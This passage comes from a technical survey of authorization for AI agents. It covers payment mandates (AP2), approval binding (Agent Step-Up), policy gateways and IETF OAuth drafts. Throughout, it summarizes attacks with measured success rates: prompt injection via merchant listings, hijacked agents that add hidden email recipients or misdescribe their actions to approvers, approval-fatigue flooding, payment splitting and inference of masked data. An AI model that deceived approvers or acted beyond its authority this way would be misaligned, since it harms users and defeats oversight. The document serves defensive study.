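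*Agenra* includes a formally verified core, meaning that a mathematical proof covers how it applies the rules. The proof doesn't cover the translation of the user's request into rules, which the application must validate. If the owner asks the agent to patch the vulnerable packages and change nothing else, and the translation omits "change nothing else", the monitor will correctly allow edits to any file that the remaining rules permit.

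*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) addresses part of this problem by separating three things: the request as the user wrote it, the part of the inferred request that existing policies allow, and the record that the server enforces. An auditor could compare them to find where a limit was lost. The comparison would still start from the written request, because the design doesn't try to determine what the user meant but didn't write.

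Muruaga's APC, a gateway for chains of agents, avoids the translation step. Whoever starts a session declares the task's permitted resources and actions in advance, and no model infers them. A mistaken translation therefore can't widen the limits, but someone has to write them for each task. The operator can choose how strictly APC enforces them. In the `warn` setting, APC allows an action outside the declared task and records it in more detail.

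## Having the user sign a particular action

PAuth prompts the user only about calls that a service cannot derive from the request. Other designs show the user a description of one action and treat the user's approval as the evidence of intent. That approval must cover the details of the action, which the approval gate in an A-JWT workflow does not cover.

### Dynamic linking in European payment law

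Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 already requires banks in the European Union to link the code that authorizes a remote payment to the amount and the payee. Under this rule, called dynamic linking, the customer must see both while authenticating, and any change to either makes the code invalid. If malware changes a transfer of 100 euros to Bob into one of 10,000 euros to a stranger, the customer's code does not work for the new transfer.

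In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) extend the idea to agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval is bound to exactly the action that follows. The European rule covers only the amount and the payee, so a payment to the right shop for the wrong product would satisfy the rule. It also has no equivalent for an agent that deletes a file or sends an email.

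### Approval on another device with CIBA

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which the OpenID Foundation standardized in 2021, lets a client ask for approval when the user is not at the client's screen:

1. The client sends a request directly to the authorization server. The request contains the scope, a hint that identifies the user, such as an email address, and optionally a short message to display.
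2. The server returns an identifier for the request and the time at which it expires.
3. The server prompts the user on a separate device, usually a phone. The user authenticates there and approves or refuses.
4. The client checks back with the request identifier, or waits for the server to notify it. If the user has approved, the client receives an access token.

Developers can combine CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests, so that the prompt shows a specific amount and payee. Kodathala and colleagues report that the identity company Auth0 offers this combination for agents. They point out that the requesting application supplies the details and that the resulting bearer token lacks the user's signature.

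The user sees the same structured details that the bank enforces, so a hijacked agent can mislead the user more easily through the free-text message, for example by writing "refund for your cancelled order". The lack of a user signature matters most in a dispute, because the bank's only evidence that the user agreed is the authorization server's record.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces signed evidence of the user's approval, called mandates. Google published version 0.1 in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) describes five roles in the current version. A shopping agent finds products and assembles the cart, and a merchant sells the products. A credential provider, such as a wallet, issues a payment credential for the purchase. The merchant's payment processor settles the payment. A trusted surface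 shows the user what they are about to authorize and obtains their consent.

A mandate is a signed token whose holder can reveal some claims and withhold others. A closed mandate covers one finished purchase, and an open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent will complete later.

| Mandate | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | The user's goals and limits for the purchase | Merchant |
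| Closed Checkout | A hash of the checkout that the merchant signed | Merchant |
| Open Payment | Payment limits, such as an amount range and permitted payees | Credential provider |
| Closed Payment | A specific amount and the same hash of the checkout | Credential provider, payment processor and any card network involved |

When the user is present, AP2 uses only the closed mandates:

1. The user tells the shopping agent what to buy. The agent assembles a cart with the merchant.
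2. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the products, quantities, price and payee.
3. The agent selects one of the user's payment methods and drafts both mandates.
4. The trusted surface displays their contents. Once the user agrees, it has the mandates signed.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token limited to this purchase.
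6. The agent gives the Checkout Mandate and the token to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and starts the payment.
7. The merchant and the payment processor issue signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the same checkout, so the agent cannot use the Payment Mandate for a different cart. The signature in step 4 comes from either the user's credential or a trusted agent provider's key. If the provider's key is used, the other parties rely on the provider to have obtained the user's consent.

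### Purchases while the user is away

If the user will be away, the trusted surface shows the open mandates instead, and the user or the agent provider signs those. A simplified Open Payment Mandate for a camera might contain:

```json
{
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "min": 0,
      "max": 5000,
      "currency": "USD"
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
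      "allowed": [{ "id": "merchant-12", "name": "Example Cameras" }]
    }
  ],
  "cnf": "(the shopping agent's public key)"
}
```

The amounts are in cents, so the limit is 50 dollars. After the user leaves, the agent assembles a cart, the merchant signs the checkout, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own private key. The merchant and the credential provider check that this key matches the one in the open mandates and that the purchase stays within the limits. They would accept a 45-dollar camera from Example Cameras and reject a 60-dollar one.

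The two flows therefore provide different evidence. A user who is present approves one exact cart, while a user who is away approves a range within which the agent chooses, much as with a spending cap in a Rich Authorization Request. An open mandate can also permit repeated purchases up to a total budget. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's reference code enforces the total only if the developer stores past payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments that are each under the budget both pass, even if their sum exceeds it.

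Mastercard's 2026 Verifiable Intent specification also records what a user authorized, as a chain of signed constraints, according to Kodathala and colleagues. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes it as a companion to AP2 that helps settle disputes after a purchase but does not prevent bad purchases. A cardholder could use the record to show that a 60-dollar charge exceeded the limit. It would be less useful for disputing a 45-dollar charge for the wrong camera, unless the constraints specified the model.

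### Gaps in AP2's checks

In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined AP2 and three other payment protocols with Tamarin, a program that analyzes mathematical models of protocols. In their models, an attacker controls the messages between the parties, and the agent may act in ways its user did not intend. For each security property, such as "one authorization causes at most one payment", Tamarin either proves that the model satisfies it or produces a sequence of steps that violates it. After the researchers added one missing check to the model, the violation disappeared and normal purchases still worked.

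Across 86 cases, they reproduced 46 known or reference problems and found 40 new ones, ten of them in AP2. They demonstrated two of the AP2 problems in its software library:

- A developer can verify a Payment Mandate without comparing it with the final checkout, because that comparison is optional. The repair is to require it before anyone issues a payment token.
- If merchants have no identifiers, the library compares their names and websites, so a different merchant with the same details can pass. The repair is to require an authenticated identifier.

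Kodathala and colleagues tried to redirect payments with a misleading merchant name, and AP2's code rejected every attempt because it compared identifiers. The second finding qualifies this result, since the protection depends on the identifiers being present. The researchers also found that AP2's sample approval card shows the merchant's chosen name but not its identifier, so two payees can look the same to the user.

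Jiang and colleagues state that their count does not represent weaknesses in live services. A payment company may add checks that the specification omits. Still, the two library problems are good evidence that a developer can follow AP2's interfaces yet leave out a necessary comparison.

Cryptocurrency payments involve a further signature from the user's wallet. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) recommends including the mandate's hash in the payment authorization that the wallet signs, so that the signature covers the cart as well as the payment.

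### Misleading information before the signature

AP2's signatures protect a purchase after approval, but not the information that led to it. Google acknowledges this in AP2's security documentation, which says that "all LLMs and Agents MUST be considered potential attackers". AP2 relies on the limits in the mandates to contain any damage they do.

Aviv and colleagues looked for such weaknesses across five ways of deploying AP2 and listed 48 threats. They scored each threat with the formula

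score = (*C* + *A*) / 2 × 0.97.

*C* is a conventional severity score from 0 to 10. *A* is the sum of ten factors specific to agents, such as autonomy and tool use, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The multiplier is 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations, not real incidents. Eight threats scored 7.0 or higher, which is rated High, in at least one deployment. Misleading an agent before the user signs has *C* = 8.3 and *A* = 6.5, for a score of 7.2. Lowering one factor by half a point would reduce this to 6.9, or Medium, so the labels are only a rough guide.

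The researchers found no complete public AP2 service to test, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight threats on it. In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for at most 50 dollars. The merchant claims that checkout may require up to 80 dollars, and the agent drafts an open mandate with an 80-dollar limit and no restriction on the payee. The user accepts the explanation and approves the mandate. The merchant then charges 80 dollars, and every signature is valid.

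As fixes, Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code, not a model, decide when to warn the user. The trusted surface should display the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction, and reject a limit higher than the user's. To check the limit, the surface must receive the user's limit from a source the agent cannot alter.

Louck and colleagues measured how often text in a merchant's product listing misled AP2's sample shopping agent. They used the Gemini Flash-Lite models that the samples specify, and one successor model:

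| Effect of the merchant's text | Success rate | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another user's payment methods | 90% | Tie each lookup to the current user's session |
| The cart differs from the products and prices shown | 56% | Compare the signed cart with a record of the listing |
| The agent chooses a more expensive product because of a claim about stock or a replacement | 73.3% | Ask the user to confirm if they set no budget |

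The researchers refined the wording of the attacks against the undefended agent, so these rates probably exceed what an attacker would achieve at first. The rates also vary by model. The 73.3 percent comes from the successor model, while the older one chose the more expensive product in 23.3 percent of cases and a model from another company in only 1.2 percent.

Louck and colleagues report that their checks on lookups and carts stop those two attacks without blocking legitimate purchases. The same checks cannot stop the agent from choosing the more expensive product, because the cart matches the listing. A user who reviews the cart will see the price but may not know that the cheaper product is still available. The experiment scored the agent's recommendation, so it doesn't show how many users would have signed.

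*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants are for shopping agents, likewise concludes that mandates are strong evidence for the facts signed in them but do not show that the cart matched the request.

A valid purchase can also give an agent more power than the user expected. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to spend 20 dollars on an isolated, read-only cloud server. The price, the mandate and the delivery receipt are all valid, but the server comes with an administrator's credentials. Zhu and Wang propose withholding anything an agent acquires until a separate check establishes what the acquired resource can do.

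### Binding an approval to its effect

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that applies the principle of dynamic linking to any tool call. It keeps both the approval and its wording out of the agent's control:

1. The agent sends its proposed call to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway, not the agent, holds the credentials for services such as email.
2. The gateway converts the call into a standard description that includes every argument and recipient, and computes its hash.
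3. If its rules require approval, the gateway stores the description and displays it as a card on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box labeled untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs with a passkey, a private key stored on the device.
5. The gateway verifies the signature and executes the stored call once. If the agent has since submitted different arguments, the gateway refuses them.

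The value that the phone signs is

*c* = SHA-256(*h*, approval number, one-time value, *g*),

where *h* is the hash of the description and *g* is the hash of a standing permission, if the user grants one. The real input is a JSON object that also contains a fixed label. A passkey doesn't display what it signs, so the user depends on the gateway's page to show the right card.

The researchers verified the design with Tamarin under three assumptions: the user decides from the trusted part of the card, only the owner can register the first passkey, and the gateway's page is honest. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

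In one test, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a hidden recipient. The agent's summary mentions only the boss, while ASU's card lists both addresses. The researchers showed each version to 15 language models acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved the email when shown the summary and refused it when shown the card.

| Test | Agent's description | ASU's card |
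|---|---|---|
| Attacks that 15 language models refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the models refused | 0% | 16% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against a simulated user who compares the request with the task | 54% | 3% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against a simulated user who believes the agent's explanation | 54% | 54% |

The AgentDojo rows cover 609 combinations of a task and an attack in which the agent lies about its action. Removing the agent's explanation from the card reduced the 54 percent in the last row to 5 percent. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most refusals of harmless requests. Without those refusals, the refusal rate for harmless requests would be about 2 percent.

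The study involved no human approvers, and the simulated user who compares everything is more careful than any real person. The study provides stronger evidence about the technical binding between an approval and a call. An agent that changed the arguments after approval succeeded every time when the approval did not specify the call, and never succeeded with ASU. In another simulation, a card that showed only the amount and payee, the details the European rule requires, let through 20 percent of attacks, compared with 6 percent for the full card.

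Asking the user for approval on a phone gave no measurable protection beyond that of a trusted card on the agent's own machine, which is unsurprising because no test compromised that machine's display. The phone should help when an attacker controls the whole machine, and a third party can verify its signature.

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten software packages that developers use to run agents. In four of the eight cases they could test, someone could change an action after the user had approved it. They found no package that produced an approval record a third party could verify.

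Even if the card is complete, the user still has to understand it. If the patcher proposes a new `package.json`, the owner could sign the hash of the exact file without noticing an unsafe version number.

### Approval fatigue

Users who see frequent prompts may start approving them without reading. Otsuka and colleagues argue that human approval through CIBA cannot keep up with the number of actions agents take, but they offer no measurement. On harmless AgentDojo tasks, ASU prompted for approval an average of 0.75 times per task. At that rate, a user whose agent completed 40 tasks a day would receive about 30 prompts a day.

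Evidence about people's behavior is limited. The high acceptance rate for permission prompts that Li and colleagues cited is consistent with fatigue, but users would also accept most prompts if most requests were harmless. To show fatigue, a study would have to measure whether people miss more bad requests as the number of prompts grows.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this effect by assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely:

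| When the gateway asks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| For every action | 35% |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

Actions that the gateway allowed without asking accounted for 25 of the 31 percentage points. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so the simulation doesn't establish which is best.

An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately by sending many requests. In ASU's simulated trials, this worked 100 percent of the time without a limit on the number of prompts, and 45 to 60 percent of the time with one. None of the seven agent packages in which the researchers could test this had such a limit.

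To reduce prompts, ASU offers an "allow similar" option that fixes the recipient and caps the amount and the number of uses. In one scenario, the option lowered the attack's success rate from 20 percent to zero for a fairly attentive simulated user but raised it from 30 to 70 percent for a careless one, whose single approval also covered later actions.

Asking the user only about large payments creates a different weakness, because an agent can split a large payment into small ones. In ASU's tests, splitting worked every time when the gateway checked each payment separately and never when it also limited the total.

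## Checking each call against a policy outside the token

A gateway can limit the total of several payments because it decides whether to allow each one when the agent requests it, and it can check a record of the earlier ones. A token issued before the first payment can't include that record or any other values that emerge later in the task.

Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call when the call is made. They want the check to consider both who passed authority to the caller and where the content that prompted the call came from, using records of each. This applies an old security principle, complete mediation, under which a system checks every access when it happens rather than relying on an earlier grant.

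A gateway or the resource server intercepts each call and collects facts such as the caller's identity, the arguments, the time and the agent's earlier calls. It compares these facts with a rule, then allows the call, denies it or asks someone whether to allow it. The token supplies some of the facts but no longer determines the result by itself. The agent must have no other route to the service, so a gateway usually holds the service's credential itself.

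### A rule for the patcher

Cedar is a policy language whose rules permit or forbid an action by some party on some resource. Suppose a gateway holds the GitHub credential and offers the patcher a tool that sets one package to one version. Two Cedar rules might read:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"vulnerability-patcher-v1",
  action == Action::"set_package_version",
  resource == Repository::"example/project"
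)
when {
  context.file == "package.json" &&
  context.known_vulnerabilities == 0
};

@transform("defer")
@approver("repo_owner")
@defer_timeout("3600")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"vulnerability-patcher-v1",
  action == Action::"merge_pull_request",
  resource == Repository::"example/project"
);
```

The file name comes from the call, and the number of vulnerabilities comes from osv.dev, which the gateway queries when the patcher makes the call. Cedar can only permit or forbid a call. The lines that begin with `@` are annotations for the surrounding gateway. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) uses annotations in this style to hold a call for approval.

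| Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|
| Set a package in `package.json` to a version with no known vulnerabilities | Allow |
| Set it to a version with a known vulnerability | Deny |
| Edit `deploy.sh` | Deny, because no rule permits it |
| Merge the pull request | Ask the owner, and deny after an hour without an answer |
| Set a package to a malicious version that osv.dev does not yet list | Allow |

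The gateway can test the rule's condition once the patcher has chosen a version, so nobody has to know the safe version in advance. The last row shows that the rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses.

### Rules that a model writes for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules from the user's request, because writing them by hand for every task would take too long. The rules allow or forbid calls to a tool depending on the arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A blocked call can end the run, prompt the user, or return a message that lets the agent try something else.

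The model also proposes new rules as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes to allow those tools too. An SMT solver, a program that tests logical formulas, then compares the old rules *P* with the new rules *P′*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the new rules take effect automatically only when

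*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change needs approval. If a planted instruction to forward the inbox leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending email, the solver detects the extra permission.

The solver confirms that the agent has gained no new authority, but not that the agent's remaining authority serves the user. If the rules allow Slack messages to anyone, planted text could make the model restrict the recipient to the attacker, and the solver would accept the new rule because it is narrower.

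With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Because these tests approved every expansion automatically, they measure how well GPT-4o wrote the rules but do not test the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial rules and the expansions, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and only 6 percent of the changes needed approval. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most attacks without Progent, and adding Progent lowered the success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 percent.

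The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that automatic updates depend on a model recognizing hostile text. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone reviews the expansions carefully.

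### Tracking where a value came from

A rule about arguments treats an email address the same way whether the user typed it or the agent found it on a web page. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets a policy distinguish between the two. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts values from them. Planted text therefore cannot change the plan, but it can still change an extracted value, such as the address for a message. For this reason, the program that runs the plan labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A policy checks these labels before every call and can refuse a recipient that came from an untrusted page.

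*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. If the sandbox allows outgoing email, a hijacked agent can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, while Shi and colleagues say it makes the agent less useful.

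*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured that drawback for FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is. If Ana, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A rule for sending messages can then require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text, such as web search results, in the message.

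In an ordinary agent, reading one untrusted email would make every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool by name without reading them. If the next step depends on the contents, a separate model without tools can answer a question about them in a fixed format, such as yes or no. In the patching system, the classifier could be limited to choosing from a fixed list of package ecosystems. Text planted in a manifest might make it choose the wrong ecosystem, but its answer could not contain an instruction to edit a system file.

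With GPT-4o, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the rules in force, Costa and colleagues found no real successes after checking the benchmark's scoring by hand. The result was partly built in, because they labeled as untrusted every data field that an attack in the benchmark uses. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where the attacks will come from. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

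| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With FIDES, average task completion across the four suites fell from 84 to 50 percent. Some of this loss occurred because GPT-4o often confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Newer models should do better still, but they cannot complete tasks that the rules block on purpose. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker would want.

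### Filtering requests and responses

The systems above control what an agent does with the data it has read. Millstone and colleagues, who work at the data company Redpanda, also control what reaches the model. Their design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), puts a gateway between the agent and the service:

1. The platform identifies the agent through a channel that the agent cannot alter.
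2. A connector translates the call into a defined action, resource and set of fields.
3. The gateway applies two policies. The data owner's policy sets the maximum access, and a policy for the particular agent can only reduce it. The result is to permit, deny or defer the call.
4. If the policies permit the call, the gateway can narrow it, for example by limiting a search to one team's records and returning at most 100.
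5. When the service responds, the gateway removes forbidden records and fields and masks sensitive text before the model receives anything.

The researchers ran 3,621 trials on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two workplace systems, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The main comparison gave agents the same six data-handling rules in their prompt, with and without OBPE:

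| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0% |
| Agent fulfilled the task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent fulfilled an allowed task safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

A language model judged whether the agent had fulfilled the task. With each family of related tasks weighted equally, OBPE reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 27.7 to 54.9).

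Agents with the prompt rules included an exact secret in 3.7 percent of their answers, compared with 27.5 percent for agents without the rules, but protected data still reached the model almost as often.

The fall in fulfilled tasks does not show how much OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. Of the 71 tasks, the policies should have denied ten and deferred two, and all twelve counted as unfulfilled. Only five should have passed through unchanged. The released version also holds deferred calls and never resumes them, so the experiment did not test the "ask" result from start to finish.

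Agents still inferred some information about values removed from responses. In four trials, agents worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the usual form of the company's addresses. In another, an agent searched on the hidden address field and learned about its contents from the number of matching rows.

### Resources that an agent acquires

A call can satisfy every rule and still return something that gives the agent new powers, such as Zhu and Wang's 20-dollar cloud server with an administrator's credentials. Some cloud providers already authorize a resource's powers separately from its creation. Amazon Web Services, for instance, requires one permission to launch a server and another to attach a particular role to it.

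Zhu and Wang generalize this into six steps: propose, reserve, dispatch, quarantine, resolve and activate. A broker reserves the money or other rights that the purchase needs and sends the order. Whatever the provider returns goes into a vault that the agent cannot open. A resolver reads the provider's authenticated records to determine what the resource can do. If a relevant detail is missing, it must assume a safe upper limit or refuse. If the broker then decides to activate the resource, the agent receives a reference to it but not its credentials, and the broker checks every later use.

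The activation decision also depends on what the agent already holds. Otherwise, an agent limited to one helper could enroll four free ones under four names. A policy can also let an agent hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing, but not both. A refund returns the money, but the purchased credential still counts toward these limits for as long as it works.

In tests with prepared sequences of events, the design accepted all 20 harmless ones and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorized start. The researchers chose these cases themselves, so the results mainly show that the code follows the design.

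Their safety proofs assume that every acquisition passes through the broker and that providers report a resource's powers reliably. The second assumption may be hard to meet. Zhu and Wang examined 32 units of material from five outside sources, and no single unit contained all the information needed for an activation decision.

### A spending cap and a request for 100 dollars

Sharma and colleagues classify a spending cap as access control, meaning a standing limit, rather than as authorization for a particular task. If a company caps an agent's payments at 500 dollars and the user tells the agent to pay 100 dollars, a payment of 499 dollars is within the cap, but the user has not authorized it.

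They place Cedar, Progent, CaMeL and FIDES on the access-control side. That classification fits a fixed Cedar policy, but not all of Progent, whose model can turn the request "pay 100 dollars" into a rule that allows a payment of exactly 100 dollars. CaMeL also takes its plan from the user's request. The distinction is more useful for sorting individual rules by whether they come from a standing policy or from the current task.

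A service can require a call to satisfy both kinds. The payment of 499 dollars then fails the task's limit. If the user asks for 800 dollars, the payment matches the request but fails the company's cap. For the six failures in the patching system, the two layers cover different ground:

| Failure | Standing policy, checked at each call | Permission for this task |
|---|---|---|
| A thief replays a token | The agent has no GitHub token to steal if the gateway holds it, but the gateway must still verify the caller | Limits the thief to the task's calls |
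| The classifier uses the patcher's credential | Stops it if the gateway can identify each agent | Limits the classifier to the task's calls |
| A false report leads to a harmful edit | Stops it if a rule excludes that file or untrusted instructions | Stops it if the task specifies the file |
| The patcher skips the approval gate | Stops it if the gateway obtains the approval itself | Stops it only if the request makes approval a condition |
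| Planted text changes a file or version | Stops it where a rule limits the value or its source | Stops it where the request fixes the value or a service can calculate it |
| The model makes a mistake | Stops it only if the call breaks a rule | Stops it only if the call departs from the request |

A release that has no known vulnerabilities but breaks the owner's program could pass both layers. The owner could make the merge rule also require the program's tests to pass, with the gateway reading the result directly from the test system. That would catch the mistake if the tests cover the part that breaks.

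## What the standards bodies have taken up

A new kind of token is harder to introduce than a gateway, which a company can put in front of its own services without asking anyone. The client, the authorization server and the resource server must all interpret the token the same way, and different companies often run them. For OAuth, the standards that define this shared interpretation come mainly from the IETF's OAuth Working Group.

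### From an individual draft to an RFC

An individual Internet-Draft has no endorsement from the IETF and expires after six months unless its author posts a new version. Its file name usually shows whether a working group has adopted it. For example, `draft-goswami-agentic-jwt` has the author's name where an adopted draft would have `ietf`. Some individual drafts have `oauth` in their names and appear on the OAuth working group's page even though the group hasn't adopted them.

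To adopt a draft, the group's chair issues a call for adoption on the mailing list. If enough members agree, the group takes control of the text. After further review in the group and the wider IETF, the draft may become an RFC, a numbered document whose text never changes. Goswami lists the intended status of A-JWT as "Informational", so it would not be an IETF standard even if it became an RFC.

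The working group has adopted the proposal behind Cross App Access. *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2025), the last individual version, dates from July 2025, and a working-group draft replaced it after a call for adoption. On 3 December 2026, Shekh-Yusef asked the group to adopt a much smaller change, a metadata setting about requiring DPoP (*Cal for adoption*, 2026).

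| Proposal | Standing | Date of latest version or status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, Token Exchange, Rich Authorization Requests, DPoP | RFCs 6749, 8693, 9396 and 9449 | 2012 to 2023 |
| OAuth 2.0 security guidance | RFC, best current practice | January 2025 |
| CIBA | OpenID Foundation standard | 2021 |
| OAuth 2.1 | Adopted draft, version -15 | March 2026 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Adopted draft, version -04 | May 2026 |
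| Transaction Tokens | Adopted draft | 2026 |
| RAR metadata and error signaling | Draft on the OAuth group's July agenda | July 2026 |
| Proof of possession with HTTP Message Signatures | Individual draft, version -03 | July 2026; expires 29 January 2027 |
| A-JWT | Individual draft, version -01 | June 2026; expires 29 December 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens for Agents | Individual draft | May 2026 |
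| Verifiable actor chains, OAuth Actor Profile, Kumar's delegation profile, Agent Operation Authorization | Individual drafts | 2026 |
| On-behalf-of extension | Individual draft, expired | February 2026 |
| Agent Authorization Profile | Individual draft, expired | August 2026 |
| AP2 | Google specification, moving to the FIDO Alliance | Version 0.2, April 2026 |
| OIDC-A, PAuth, APC, Agent Step-Up, Progent, FIDES | Research proposals | 2025 and 2026 |

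A-JWT appears to have no version newer than -01, and no thread about it seems to exist on the OAuth mailing list.

### Thirty-two drafts in six months

The IETF's OAuth group met online on 1 June 2026 to discuss agents (*Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). George Fletcher, who also works on transaction tokens, had asked Claude to find and classify the drafts on agents and delegation. Claude found 32 from the previous six months, seven of them about the mechanics of delegation. A-JWT appears in the minutes only as a title, "Secure Intent Protocol", listed under adjacent and cross-cutting work.

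Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the OAuth group. Fletcher also mentioned a figure above 70, but he was counting web links, some to work outside the IETF, so the two counts may not measure the same thing.

Fletcher said there was too much for one person to read and asked how many of the drafts had deployments and how many were AI-generated. Another participant, Bjorn Hjelm, objected that people were offering solutions before agreeing on the problem. Several authors also use the abbreviation AIP for different protocols.

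Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, speaking as chair, said documents the group had already adopted would come first. For anything else, he wanted to see discussion on the mailing list and people willing to implement and deploy it. A-JWT does poorly on these criteria because its only known implementation is Goswami's own prototype.

At the July meeting in Vienna, the group spent part of two sessions on agents. The IETF (2026) agenda lists a gap analysis of agent authorization, a talk on use cases from the KYAPay payment project, and a proposal to connect OAuth to policy languages. It includes no presentation on A-JWT or PAuth.

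The group then held a series of online meetings in September and scheduled more for October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes them as examining whether old OAuth assumptions still hold when authorization changes during a task and agents act with less human involvement. She cautions that the proposals differ in maturity and that the group hasn't accepted a proposal just because it has discussed it. The 14 September meeting was about HTTP Message Signatures.

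Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that agents came up again at IETF 127 in San Francisco, in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in a separate session on tracing delegation and agents' interactions. In June, Fletcher had called auditing a gap and asked whether another group should handle it.

Some of this work concerns the agent's task. A draft by Kasselman and others (2026) has sections on an agent's "mission" and on using OAuth 2.0 as the framework for delegation. A mission could fill a gap left by Rich Authorization Requests, which describe permitted access but give the task no identifier. If the patcher receives two tokens for the same job ten minutes apart, their `authorization_details` need not link them. A durable record of the task at the authorization server could link them, and the owner could then end the task and all its tokens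 at once. Someone would still have to describe the task correctly in that record.

### Proof of possession with HTTP Message Signatures

In *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures*, Richer, Parecki and colleagues (2026) propose another way to tie an access token to the client's key. The client signs selected parts of the request and lists them in a header, rather than attaching a separate proof as in DPoP. The resource server uses the list to reconstruct the signed text from the request, then verifies the signature with the client's public key.

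The selected parts can include a hash of the request body, which a DPoP proof does not cover. A bank that reads the amount and payee from the body would have to require that hash, because a signature that covers only the method and address would leave them unprotected, as DPoP does.

As with DPoP, a hijacked client can still produce valid signatures. The proposal protects a call after the agent has chosen it, while PAuth and Agent Step-Up try to determine whether the user wanted that call.

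### Cross App Access, step by step

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, specify the exchange that Okta promotes as Cross App Access. It combines token exchange with RFC 7523, an existing standard for using a signed JWT to obtain an access token. Suppose an employee wants the patching application to record each fix in the company's ticket system, and both applications use the company's identity provider for single sign-on:

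1. The employee signs in to the patching application through the identity provider. The application receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who has signed in.
2. The application sends the assertion back to the identity provider and asks for access to the ticket system, for example with the scope `tickets.write`.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows this connection for this employee, the provider returns a signed JWT addressed to the ticket system's authorization server.
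4. The application presents that JWT to the ticket system's authorization server, which already trusts the identity provider for sign-on.
5. The authorization server verifies the JWT and issues its own access token.
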